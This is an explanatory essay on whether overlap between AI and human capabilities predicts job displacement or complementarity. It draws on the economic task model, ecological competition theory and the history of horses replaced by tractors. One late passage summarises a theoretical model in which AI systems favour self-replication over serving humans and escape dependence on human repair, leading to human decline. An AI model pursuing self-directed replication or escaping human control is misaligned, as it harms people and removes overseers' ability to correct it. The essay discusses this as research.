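# Does overlap between AI and human capabilities predict whether AI replaces workers or complements them?

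## What it means for AI to replace or complement a worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do work that people would otherwise be paid to do, and it can make the work they keep more valuable. Economists call a machine a substitute for a kind of labour if demand for that labour falls when the machine gets better or cheaper, and a complement if demand rises. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) give self-checkout machines as an example of a substitute for cashiers, and autopilots as an example of a complement to pilots.

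A common claim is that AI will displace workers where it is good at the same things they are, and make their work more valuable where it is good at different things. If this is true, forecasters could predict job losses by comparing what AI does well with what people do well, and developers who wanted to protect wages could build AI systems that are strong where people are weak.

The claim contains two predictions, that similarity leads to substitution and that dissimilarity leads to complementarity, and either could hold without the other. Even if every machine resembling a worker lowered demand for that worker, a machine quite unlike the worker might still leave demand unchanged or lower it by another route. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, although the machines could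 neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. This example is ambiguous because the machines resembled tellers only slightly across the teller's abilities but closely on the task of paying out cash. The two predictions therefore need separate tests, and each test depends on whether resemblance is measured across a worker's abilities or on a particular task.

### A clerk and a program

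In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeping firm employs a clerk and is considering buying a program. The clerk's job consists of four tasks, where a task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service. The table shows how many pieces of work the clerk and the program each complete properly per hour on each task.

| Task | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 30 | 300 |
| Matching payments to bank statements | 20 | 200 |
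| Settling disputed bills | 5 | 1 |
| Checking the credit of new customers | 10 | 2 |

Each column of numbers is a capability profile, a record of how well a person or machine performs on each of a set of tasks or abilities. Overlap is the degree to which two profiles are strong on the same tasks or abilities. Here the program equals or exceeds the clerk on two of the four tasks, which suggests an overlap of 50 per cent. Another measure could give partial credit for the tasks the program does badly. The program works at a fifth of the clerk's speed on disputes and credit checks, so with full credit for the other two tasks, the average is 60 per cent.

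Both figures measure overlap in tasks. Measuring overlap in abilities would give yet another figure, since the clerk and the program can both read a document and do arithmetic, but only the clerk can calm an angry customer. Overlap in outputs might be close to zero, because the program alone cannot deliver a set of books that a client would accept. Most research on AI and employment uses a stand-in for overlap called exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

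Even complete overlap does not determine who should do which tasks. A later version of the program might settle 20 disputes an hour and check the credit of 50 customers, making it faster than the clerk at everything. But in the time it takes to settle one dispute, the program could enter 15 invoices, while the clerk could enter only 6 in the time the clerk needs to settle one. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in disputes, meaning that the firm gives up less other work when the clerk handles them. If the program's hours are limited, the firm gets more done by leaving disputes to the clerk.

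Comparative advantage determines which task the clerk keeps, but it does little to determine what that task pays. Suppose the firm can buy unlimited hours of the program at $4 each, and the program settles 20 disputes an hour. Each settled dispute then costs the firm 20 cents. A clerk who settles five an hour is worth $1 an hour to the firm if customers don't care who deals with them.

### The task model

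Economists use what they call the task model to work out how buying a technology affects workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane built an early version to explain why computers seemed to favour educated workers. Computers at the time worked by following explicit rules, so the economists called a task "routine" if a programmer could write its rules down. They argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine ones, such as solving problems and persuading others.

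That is close to the two-part claim, with a condition that popular versions tend to drop. Routine and nonroutine tasks must be imperfect substitutes for each other, so that an employer cannot make up for a shortage of one by piling on more of the other. The condition is visible in their equation for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together, so no employer pays more for a unit of routine labour than for the computing that would replace it, and when computing gets cheaper, the pay for routine work falls in proportion. N multiplies the rest, so more routine input, whether from workers or computers, makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. If β is one half, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing cuts the pay for a unit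 of routine work by 1 per cent and raises the pay for a unit of nonroutine work by about the same amount. Workers who are nearly as good at one kind of task as the other then move into nonroutine work.

The complementarity comes from the way tasks multiply together to make a product, and a difference in abilities alone would not produce it. Suppose that the bookkeeping program makes fewer mistakes entering invoices than the clerk did, and that most disputes began with such mistakes. Demand for the clerk's skill in settling disputes then falls, so the program is a substitute for that skill even though it is still poor at settling disputes itself.

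To test their model, Autor and colleagues matched official US job descriptions to employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later took up computers faster. If one industry's share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the model predicted that its share of workers using a computer would be about 13 points higher by 1997. Between 1970 and 1998, employment also shifted from occupations heavy in routine tasks to those heavy in analysis and dealing with people. These results are decent but not overwhelming support for both predictions. The routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use among 140 industries, and analytic work had begun to grow in the 1960s, before computers could have done much to cause it. The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has also moved since 2003, when the examples of nonroutine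 tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo generalised the model in papers published in 2018 and 2019. In their version, technology can also create new tasks. A new machine changes the demand for labour through three effects.

The first effect is displacement. When a firm uses a program to process invoices and bank statements, it needs fewer hours of clerks' time for each set of books. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) treats the machine as a perfect substitute for the worker on a single task, as a welding robot can be for a welder when welding car parts. The same machine can still be a poor substitute for everything the worker does.

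Automating a task can lower a firm's costs, which lets it charge less and sell more. This is the productivity effect, and it raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Its size depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person. A clerk who earns $24 an hour and enters 30 invoices in that time costs the firm 80 cents an invoice. If a program does the same work for 75 cents an invoice, the clerk loses the task and the firm saves almost nothing. At 2 cents, the clerk still loses the task, but the firm saves enough to bring in new business. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save very little "so-so" technologies, and these are the most likely to leave workers worse off. So a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one that overlaps with them on the same tasks.

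The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. Somebody at the bookkeeping firm, for example, may now have to investigate the odd transactions that the program flags. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites estimates that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks may not arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, and they may not pay well. The paper gives the example of Amazon, which created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, where the necessary skills were already common and pay was low.

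The three effects can add up to a gain or a loss. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) estimate part of the total by comparing 500 groups of US workers, sorted by traits such as education and age, between 1980 and 2016. Where automation removed 10 per cent of a group's tasks, the group's pay fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per person by 8.2 per cent. Where a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative pay rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. These comparisons leave out any effect of cheaper production on everybody's pay, so they are good evidence that losing tasks hurts a group's relative standing but poor evidence about whether the group ended up poorer in absolute terms.

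In the model, a machine can also augment workers without complementing them. Automation moves a task from a person to a machine, while augmentation makes the person better at a task they keep. An augmenting machine is a complement only if it raises demand for the workers' labour. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes each job sooner, but if customers do not want much more wiring at the lower price, the trade needs fewer electricians.

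### Losing a task, a job or a livelihood

"Displacement" can refer to a task, a job or a worker, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about AI. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has ten clerks, each working 160 hours a month, and 800 clients. Each client takes two hours a month, one for invoices and bank statements and one for disputes and credit checks. The program takes over the invoices and bank statements, so each clerk can now handle 160 clients, up from 80.

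The clerks have lost two tasks in either case. If the number of clients stays at 800, the firm needs five clerks, so five jobs are lost too. If lower fees bring in 1,920 clients, it needs twelve clerks, two more than before, even though the job has lost half its work. The break-even point is 1,600 clients. Whether the firm ends up above or below it depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which can't be determined from the two capability profiles.

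Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) gives a milder example of the same thing. Because of the internet, the blogger no longer had to walk into the library stacks to find cited articles. The blogger kept the job and checked many more citations because each check had become so much easier.

A change in the number of jobs doesn't show what happens to individual workers. If AI takes over data entry, a clerk who was superb at it but hopeless with angry customers may have to leave the firm even as it grows from ten clerks to twelve. The firm could also go from ten clerks to five without dismissing anyone, if some retire and others move to sales. Economic models mostly compare conditions before a change with conditions after everyone has adjusted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list this as a gap in the research, because displaced workers spend time unemployed and find that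 their skills do not match the vacancies.

The firm's growth can also mislead, because its 1,120 extra clients may have come from rivals that had no program and then laid off clerks. Restrepo warns that firms adopting automation can be expected to grow relative to competitors, and that we can't infer anything about employment in the whole economy from their growth.

Pay adds a further complication because it can move in the opposite direction from employment. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two US occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from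 $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained after computers took over the others. Accounting clerks lost mainly easier work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that need training. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and it paid more. Inventory clerks lost the harder work and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter and pay fell. The same pattern held on average across 303 occupations. Pay fell and employment rose where automation removed expert tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed inexpert ones. This explanation depends on each worker having to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers already had as much bookkeeping as they wanted. Even so, the two occupations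 are strong evidence against predicting outcomes from a measure of overlap alone. Both had plenty of routine work for computers to take over, but employment fell and pay rose for accounting clerks, while the opposite happened for inventory clerks.

Hollywood screenwriters seem to have understood the distinction. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues observe that writers welcomed word processors, which saved them labour, but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the skill studios pay them for.

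To judge whether a case supports or contradicts the claim, we therefore need to know how much the machine's capabilities overlapped with the worker's, and whether anyone measured that overlap on abilities, tasks or outputs. We also need to know what happened to pay, and what happened to employment both across the occupation and in the firms that bought the machine. Finally, we need to know what else could have affected employment and pay at the time, such as changes in customers' incomes, the supply of qualified people or the price of a rival product.

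## Niche overlap between competing species

The claim that capability overlap predicts whether AI replaces workers or complements them resembles an older idea in ecology. Two species that use the same resources in the same place compete, and if their needs are similar enough, one drives the other out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. A species' niche is roughly how it lives, including what it eats, where and when. Niche overlap is the degree to which two species use the same resources. Ecologists have studied it with experiments and equations for about a century, in settings much simpler than a labour market.

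### Gause's tubes and MacArthur's trees

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause ran the best-known experiments, which he described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two single-celled animals, *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*, in small tubes of salt solution. Each mixed tube started with 20 animals of each species. Every day he replaced the liquid, added a fixed ration of bacteria as food, and removed a tenth of the animals to count them.

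Either species could live in the tubes indefinitely on its own. On the smaller of two rations, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When they shared a tube, both grew for about five days, until they were eating all the food. After that, one species could gain only at the other's expense. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so after the daily removals it replaced its losses and also took some of the food that the removed *P. caudatum* would have eaten. *P. caudatum* gradually died out. Gause had only two or three tubes of each mixture, but one species always displaced the other.

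Overlap did not determine which species would win. The bacteria in these tubes produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum*'s growth. When Gause and two colleagues left those bacteria out, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* better tolerated the animals' own waste. Either species could then win, depending on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more.

Exclusion also depended on the tube offering only one way to feed. In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause reports an experiment in which the food was a mixture of bacteria, which floated in the upper layer, and yeast, which sank. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria, and a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, made better use of the yeast. Both could live anywhere in the tube, and both survived. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum*,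 which died out when grown with *P. aurelia*, also coexisted with *P. bursaria*. This is good evidence for the role of overlap, because the same species survived with one competitor but not with the other.

Five species of small, insect-eating warbler breed in the evergreen forests of Vermont and Maine, according to the Ecological Society of America's *Population Ecology of Some Warblers of Northeastern Coniferous Forests* (2016). Stanford University's *MacArthur's Warblers* explains that some ornithologists had thought all five occupied the same niche. The warblers therefore seemed to break the rule, because only one species should have remained in the forests.

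Robert MacArthur divided the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long each species fed in each zone. He reported in 1958 that the Cape May warbler fed mostly near the top and the outer tips of the branches, the bay-breasted warbler nearer the middle of the tree, and the myrtle warbler lower down. The species also differed in how they hunted, but their feeding zones still overlapped a good deal.

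This is weaker evidence than Gause's because MacArthur did not remove one species to see whether the others spread into its part of the tree. His study shows that the birds divided up the trees, but not that this division kept all five species there. Any two species will differ in something if a researcher looks hard enough, so ecologists had to say how much difference is enough for coexistence before they could test exclusion.

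### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for competition in the 1920s and 1930s. For two species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ is the population of species 1, and dN₁/dt is how fast it is growing or shrinking. r₁ is how fast the species multiplies when it has plenty of room. K₁ is its carrying capacity, the population the environment can support when the species lives there alone. The bracket is the share of that capacity still free.

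The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 limits the growth of species 1, relative to an additional member of species 1. At 0, species 2 has no effect on species 1. At 0.5, it takes two members of species 2 to have the same effect as one additional member of species 1, and at 1 it takes only one.

The two coefficients in a pair can differ, and they can exceed 1. Gause also grew two yeasts together and estimated the coefficients at 3.15 in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The alcohol that yeast produces eventually stops its growth, and one of the yeasts produced about twice as much per unit of volume. When Gause let in a little more oxygen, the coefficients changed to 1.25 and 0.85. So a competition coefficient depends on the conditions as well as the two species.

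To find out whether two species can coexist, we can ask whether each would increase from very low numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, calls this the mutual invasion criterion. If species 1 has only just arrived, N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so the bracket in the first equation becomes 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁. That is positive only if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can increase only if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. If both coefficients equal α, the two conditions combine into one:

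α < K₁/K₂ < 1/α

At α = 0.5, the species coexist as long as the ratio of their carrying capacities is between 0.5 and 2. At α = 0.9, the ratio must be between 0.9 and 1.11, so an advantage of about a tenth is enough for one species to eliminate the other. If we treat carrying capacity as a measure of efficiency, a species can survive a rival five times as efficient only if α is below 0.2.

A species can survive competition but still lose much of its population, even when overlap is small, if its competitor has a much larger carrying capacity. If the carrying capacities are 500 and 100 and α is only 0.1, the condition holds and the weaker species persists, but at a population of about 50 instead of 100.

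The equations allow four outcomes, which Nguyen and Yin (2016) set out in *Coexistence and Exclusion of Stochastic Competitive Lotka-Volterra Models*. Both species may persist, or either species 1 or species 2 may win regardless of the starting numbers. In the fourth case, each species holds back the other more than it holds back itself, and the one with a sufficient head start wins. With equal carrying capacities, this happens when both competition coefficients are above 1.

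### How similar two species can be

In 1967, MacArthur and Richard Levins connected α to a measurable distance between niches. Imagine that a forest's insects lie along a line from smallest to largest. Each bird species eats mostly insects near its preferred size, and its use of other sizes falls off in a bell curve. Let w be the width of the curve (its standard deviation) and d the distance between the preferred sizes of two species. MacArthur and Levins defined α as the chance that members of the two species go after the same size of insect, divided by the chance that two members of the same species do. For bell curves of equal width, this gives:

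α = exp(−d²/4w²)

| Distance between niches | α | Carrying capacity ratios that allow coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| d = w | 0.78 | 0.78 to 1.28 |
| d = 2w | 0.37 | 0.37 to 2.72 |
| d = 3w | 0.11 | 0.11 to 9.49 |

A species can withstand a rival with an advantage of up to 28 per cent at a distance of one width, and one with a ninefold advantage at three widths.

A species with a neighbour on each side needs more room than a species with only one neighbour. Suppose three species sit at equal distances along the line and have equal carrying capacities. Any two of them could coexist without the third at any α below 1. But with all three present, the middle species can't re-establish itself if its α with each neighbour exceeds about 0.54, which happens when they are less than about 1.6 widths apart. We therefore can't tell whether it will survive by comparing it with one rival at a time.

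From results like these, ecologists took the idea of limiting similarity, that species closer than some minimum distance cannot coexist. Peter Chesson put the matter more generally in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), by separating two influences on coexistence. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its rivals, as eating different food does. Equalising mechanisms reduce the differences in the species' average fitness, meaning how well each is adapted overall to the place where they live. A later chapter by Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, gives the condition for a model in which animals compete for living resources:

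ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ is niche overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ is average fitness. To calculate κ, Chesson takes the most a species could harvest, subtracts what it needs to maintain itself, and divides by how sensitive its growth is to changes in the supply of resources. If ρ is two thirds, one species must be more than one and a half times as fit as the other to exclude it. If ρ is 1, any advantage is enough. Gause's tubes were close to this extreme. In the equations, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* were exactly matched when judged by how much food each needed per unit of volume, so any mixture of the two could have lasted. Faster growth under the daily removals was enough for one species to exclude the other.

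Species can therefore coexist more easily when their overall fitness is similar, but less easily when they use similar resources. People who say that AI is becoming more like human workers could mean either kind of similarity. The bookkeeping program matched or beat the clerk on two of the four tasks, an overlap of 50 per cent. If the program became five times as fast at everything, the overlap would rise to 100 per cent, even though its relative strengths and weaknesses would be the same. In Chesson's terms, only the difference in fitness would have grown.

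Later work has cast doubt on any universal limit to how similar coexisting species can be. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, show that the limit depends on how competition weakens as species become less alike. If competition falls away from a sharp peak, and the environment favours no part of the line, any number of species can coexist in the model, however similar they are. If competition stays almost constant up to some distance and then drops steeply, species end up spaced at about 1.4 times that distance. The bell curve that ecologists usually assume lies on the boundary between these cases, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Other versions of the model produce clusters of nearly identical species separated by gaps.

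Changing conditions can also protect a species. Stevenson simulated two kinds of forager that ate the same food and differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant environment, the faster breeder always drove out the slower one, after an average of 654 generations in one pairing. When summers alternated with winters, both could persist within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. The slow breeders carried stored food into winter, and the fast breeders recovered quickly afterward. An ecologist could call this a difference in niche, since the two foragers did well at different times of year. But if any difference found to help them coexist can count as a niche difference, the principle of competitive exclusion is hard to refute. Chesson's condition, that two species must be more evenly matched to coexist the more they overlap, is weaker but holds up better.

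### No overlap and no benefit

None of this is a reason to expect different species to help each other. If α is zero, meaning their niches don't overlap, each species settles at its own carrying capacity, and removing one has no effect on the other.

Both species gain only if both α coefficients are negative, meaning that each species increases the population the other can sustain. If two species have carrying capacities of 100 and both coefficients are −0.2, each reaches a population of 125. Bees and flowering plants benefit each other because the plant supplies nectar and the bee carries pollen. Using different resources is not enough to produce this benefit, since bees and mushrooms also use different resources, yet bees do not generally help mushrooms.

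Gause distinguished two routes to a stable mixture of species in *The Principles of Biocoenology*. In "two-niches" stabilisation, each species has the advantage in its own niche, but neither helps the other. In "symbiotic" stabilisation, at least one species helps the other.

A species can benefit even from one whose niche overlaps its own completely. In the first days of Gause's mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with *P. aurelia* than without it, apparently because the bacteria were too dense at first and *P. aurelia* thinned them out. Gause put the coefficient at close to −1 for that period. Once food ran short, *P. aurelia* competed with *P. caudatum* and eliminated it.

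Competition theory therefore doesn't support the half of the claim that says dissimilar AI will raise the value of human work. For that to happen, AI must supply something that makes human work more productive or more wanted. In Autor, Levy and Murnane's output equation, this happens because routine work is multiplied by nonroutine work. An AI system that designs computer chips has little overlap with a hairdresser, but that alone gives customers no reason to pay more for haircuts.

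### Day care centres in Toronto

Joel Baum and Jitendra Singh applied the theory to human organisations in *Organizational Niches and the Dynamics of Organizational Founding* (1994), a study of where new day care centres opened in Toronto. They defined a centre's niche as the ages of children its licence allowed it to enrol. Two centres that take children of the same ages overlap completely, while a centre that takes only babies does not overlap with one that takes only school-age children.

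Baum and Singh calculated each niche's overlap density by adding up its overlaps with all existing centres. Non-overlap density was the number of existing centres minus the overlap density. If a city has 20 centres, and a proposed centre would overlap by half with ten of them and not at all with the other ten, the overlap density is 5 and the non-overlap density is 15. Baum and Singh predicted that overlap density would discourage people from opening a centre in that niche, and that non-overlap density would encourage them.

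Both predictions held, and they held again when Baum and Singh separated nearby centres from distant ones. Competition theory predicts the result for overlap, but not the positive effect of non-overlapping centres. To explain that effect, Baum and Singh proposed that centres for other age groups can increase demand for day care and make it more socially acceptable. A centre for toddlers, for example, might produce customers for a centre that takes four-year-olds. A florist on the same street has no overlap with a day care centre either, but it probably wouldn't increase demand for day care or make it more acceptable.

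The study is a fair test of the competitive half of the theory, but it leaves the source of the benefit uncertain. Neighbourhoods with many young families attract centres of every kind, so rising demand could explain some of the positive effect even if no centre helped another. Population growth is a less likely explanation for the negative effect of overlap, because it would increase foundings. The study also counted new centres, and did not directly measure the income of existing ones or the pay of their staff. Age range was only one part of a centre's niche. *Toward an institutional ecology of organizational founding* (Baum and Oliver, 1996), a later analysis of foundings in Metropolitan Toronto, also took account of whether centres were nonprofit or for-profit, and of institutional conditions as well as competition.

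### From species to workers

Two species compete only if they use the same limited resource. For workers and AI, the nearest equivalent is what customers spend on a service. If clients will pay for only a limited amount of bookkeeping, each set of books a program produces leaves less work for clerks. Hernández-García and colleagues mention technologies competing for a market as another example of this kind of competition.

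It also seems reasonable to expect that, as in ecology, the effect of overlap depends on the size of the rival's advantage. An AI system that does a tenth of an occupation's work may have little effect on jobs while it costs about as much as the workers do. If its cost falls by a factor of 50, the same overlap could have a large effect. Overlap in knowledge plays a similar role in some economic models of AI. However, the abilities of competing species usually change slowly, while AI can improve substantially within a year. A measurement of overlap or relative advantage may therefore be out of date before anyone observes the effect on jobs.

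The comparison also fails in other ways, most of which favour the worker. Carrying capacity is fixed in the basic equations, but the market for bookkeeping can grow when the price falls. A clerk can also accept lower pay, an option with no equivalent for *P. caudatum*, so competition may reduce earnings while employment barely changes. Pay can fall only so far because it has to cover the cost of living, and a similar limit contributed to the decline of working horses.

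People can also retrain within a few months or years, whereas a species usually takes many generations to change its way of life. And because people trade, a clerk who is worse than AI at every task may still have a comparative advantage in some of them, unlike a species, which has nothing to offer a rival that is better at everything.

AI also differs from a competing species because people own it. None of the food that *P. aurelia* captured came back to *P. caudatum*, but the profits from a bookkeeping program go to its owners, who may spend them on things that other people make. Customers also gain if their fees fall. This is a reason to doubt that AI would make people as a group poorer, though a clerk who loses a job and owns no shares could still be worse off.

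Ownership also gives people some control over which machines multiply. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model in which this control matters more than overlap. AI systems in the model can spend resources on serving humans or only on replicating themselves. Copies of the same system share software and hardware, so they can all fail at once and may then need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, natural selection can favour helpfulness even though serving humans slows replication.

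The insurance is worth having only if people can tell which systems were helpful and the systems can't easily restore themselves. Lo and Zhao show that either condition can weaken. AI may get better at repairing itself, or there may be so many AI systems that each gets too little human help. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, that helpfulness may not be enough to prevent human decline.

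Lo and Zhao's result is theoretical. They assume that self-directed AI harms humans and that its influence increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people, so the model can't show whether competition over the same work would cause such harm. In the model, the outcome also depends on whether AI needs people to recover from failures. If it does, a shrinking human population makes AI more vulnerable too, and under the model's assumptions AI can't drive humans to extinction. If AI can recover and grow on its own, humans lose that protection, even if its capabilities overlap with ours no more than before.

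## Horses, railways and motor vehicles

Working horses faced two new technologies in little more than a century. Their numbers grew after railways arrived and collapsed after motor vehicles and tractors arrived. Because the horse was the worker in both cases, the comparison is a useful test of whether overlap predicts displacement.

### Railways needed horses at both ends

Railways overlapped with horses on one task, hauling loads over long distances, which horses did slowly and at great expense. But trains could not leave their tracks, so goods and passengers still needed another way to reach the station. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power* (2009), the historian Ann Norton Greene argues in *Horses at Work* that steam engines therefore required millions of horses to complement them. In Philadelphia, Greene's essay *Horses* in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia reports,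 horses carried freight between depots that no line connected. They also pulled railway cars downtown, because the city at first banned steam engines from its centre for fear of fire and explosions.

Suppose a team of horses needed ten days to haul a load between two cities, and a railway reduced their work to one day of collection and delivery. Each load would then need a tenth as much horse work, so total horse work would rise only if traffic grew more than tenfold. Traffic did grow enormously. In ten large US cities, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, rose by 328 per cent between 1870 and 1900, according to Access Magazine, while the population rose by 105 per cent. The number of teamsters per resident therefore roughly doubled. Incomes were also rising, so railways probably caused only part of the increase.

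Other inventions made horses more productive. When companies put horse-drawn buses on rails, the buses went 50 per cent faster and each horse could pull twice the load. Fares fell, and by 1890 the average New Yorker was taking 297 rides a year. On farms, horses pulled the new mechanical reapers.

### Motor vehicles took the short journeys

Electric and petrol vehicles could do the local work that trains had left to horses. Electric streetcars had replaced most streetcar horses by 1900, and lorries took over city freight in the 1920s. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor, cites figures showing that the number of US horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 0.38 million in 1925. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia puts the fall in cities at only half between 1910 and 1930, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

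The change took about 40 years on farms. The table combines animal counts from the US Bureau of the Census's 1959 Census of Agriculture with Olmstead and Rhode's tractor figures.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Farms with a tractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 1870 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1900 | 21.5 | almost 0 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 13.5 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 23.1 |
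| 1950 | 7.6 | 46.9 |
| 1959 | 2.9 | 72.3 |

The rise in horse numbers before 1900 is weak evidence that railways increased demand for horses, because the US population grew almost as fast and settlers were opening new farms. The fall after 1920 is easier to attribute to tractors, which supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on US farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960. The share of farms with a tractor understates how quickly this change happened, because large farms were the first to buy tractors.

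One reason the fall took decades is that early tractors could do only some of a horse's tasks. They could plough and help harvest grain, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton without crushing the crop. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that 96 per cent of the tractors that the main manufacturers built between 1917 and 1928 were of this limited kind. In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which stood high enough off the ground to work among row crops, and its rivals copied it. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall made up more than 85 per cent of production between 1933 and 1940.

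Wheat farmers bought tractors before corn farmers did, as we would expect if overlap in tasks matters. Gross compared counties in the Midwest and found that between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth in tractor ownership, while the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. These results held when Gross allowed for farm size, local prices, credit and government relief. This is good evidence that overlap predicts displacement, although Gross measured tractor ownership and did not count the horses that farmers gave up.

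Farmers who bought a tractor often kept horses for the remaining tasks. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. The average value of a farm horse fell from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 at the start of 1939, according to a reference entry reposted as *1938* (2013). Consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent over the same period, so the real fall was larger. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors changed the prices of horses and feed, which helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between tractors and horses.

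By the 1950s, horses did little except light work. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that in 1956 horse-drawn machines still planted about 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses did so on fewer than ten days that year. Nearly half of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly dog and cat food.

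### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983), a chapter reposted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Economists often replied that these workers would find jobs in other industries. Leontief saw no more reason to assume this than to assume that horses displaced from farms and transport would be put to other productive uses.

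Leontief also doubted that lower wages would solve the problem. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats, but tractors would keep improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. Workers' pay also has a lower limit, and he thought there was little room to cut it.

Leontief's forecast has not come true for American workers as a whole. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. That is decent evidence against what Leontief expected from the computers of his time, but weaker evidence about AI that can also do work nobody can write down the rules for.

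Leontief had already written in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He proposed shortening working hours and supplementing wages with government payments. Voting for such policies would protect people's incomes, but it would not make their labour worth more to employers.

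People can also learn new tasks, and they can look for or invent new work themselves. Horses took on new work too, in streetcars, reapers and construction, but only when somebody built the machines for them to pull. New work protects people's pay only if AI does not learn the new tasks just as quickly.

Another reply is that people, unlike horses, own the machines and buy what they produce. But owners may spend their profits on more AI instead of on other people's work, and a worker with no assets and no wage has nothing to spend. Customers may still want people for their own sake, as some people want horses. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, almost all for recreation, which was more than in 1960 but far fewer than in 1918.

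### Why comparative advantage didn't save the horse

Economists sometimes offer comparative advantage as a reason to expect well-paid human work even if AI becomes better at everything. The example of horses shows that this argument is incomplete. Suppose a horse can plough 2 acres a day or plant 8, and a tractor can plough 20 acres a day or plant 40. The tractor is better at both tasks. But in the time it takes to plant one acre, the tractor could plough half an acre, while the horse could plough only a quarter of an acre. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in planting.

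Now suppose farmers can hire as many tractors as they like at $20 a day. Planting an acre by tractor costs 50 cents, so a horse that plants 8 acres a day saves its owner $4. If feed and care cost $3 per working day, the horse is worth keeping. But if tractor hire falls to $10 a day, the same 8 acres are worth only $2. If the horse ploughed instead, its 2 acres would be worth only $1. The horse has the same comparative advantage in planting as before, but it now costs its owner $1 a day more than it earns. Drivers' wages, which the example ignores, would widen the gap because a horse takes longer over each acre.

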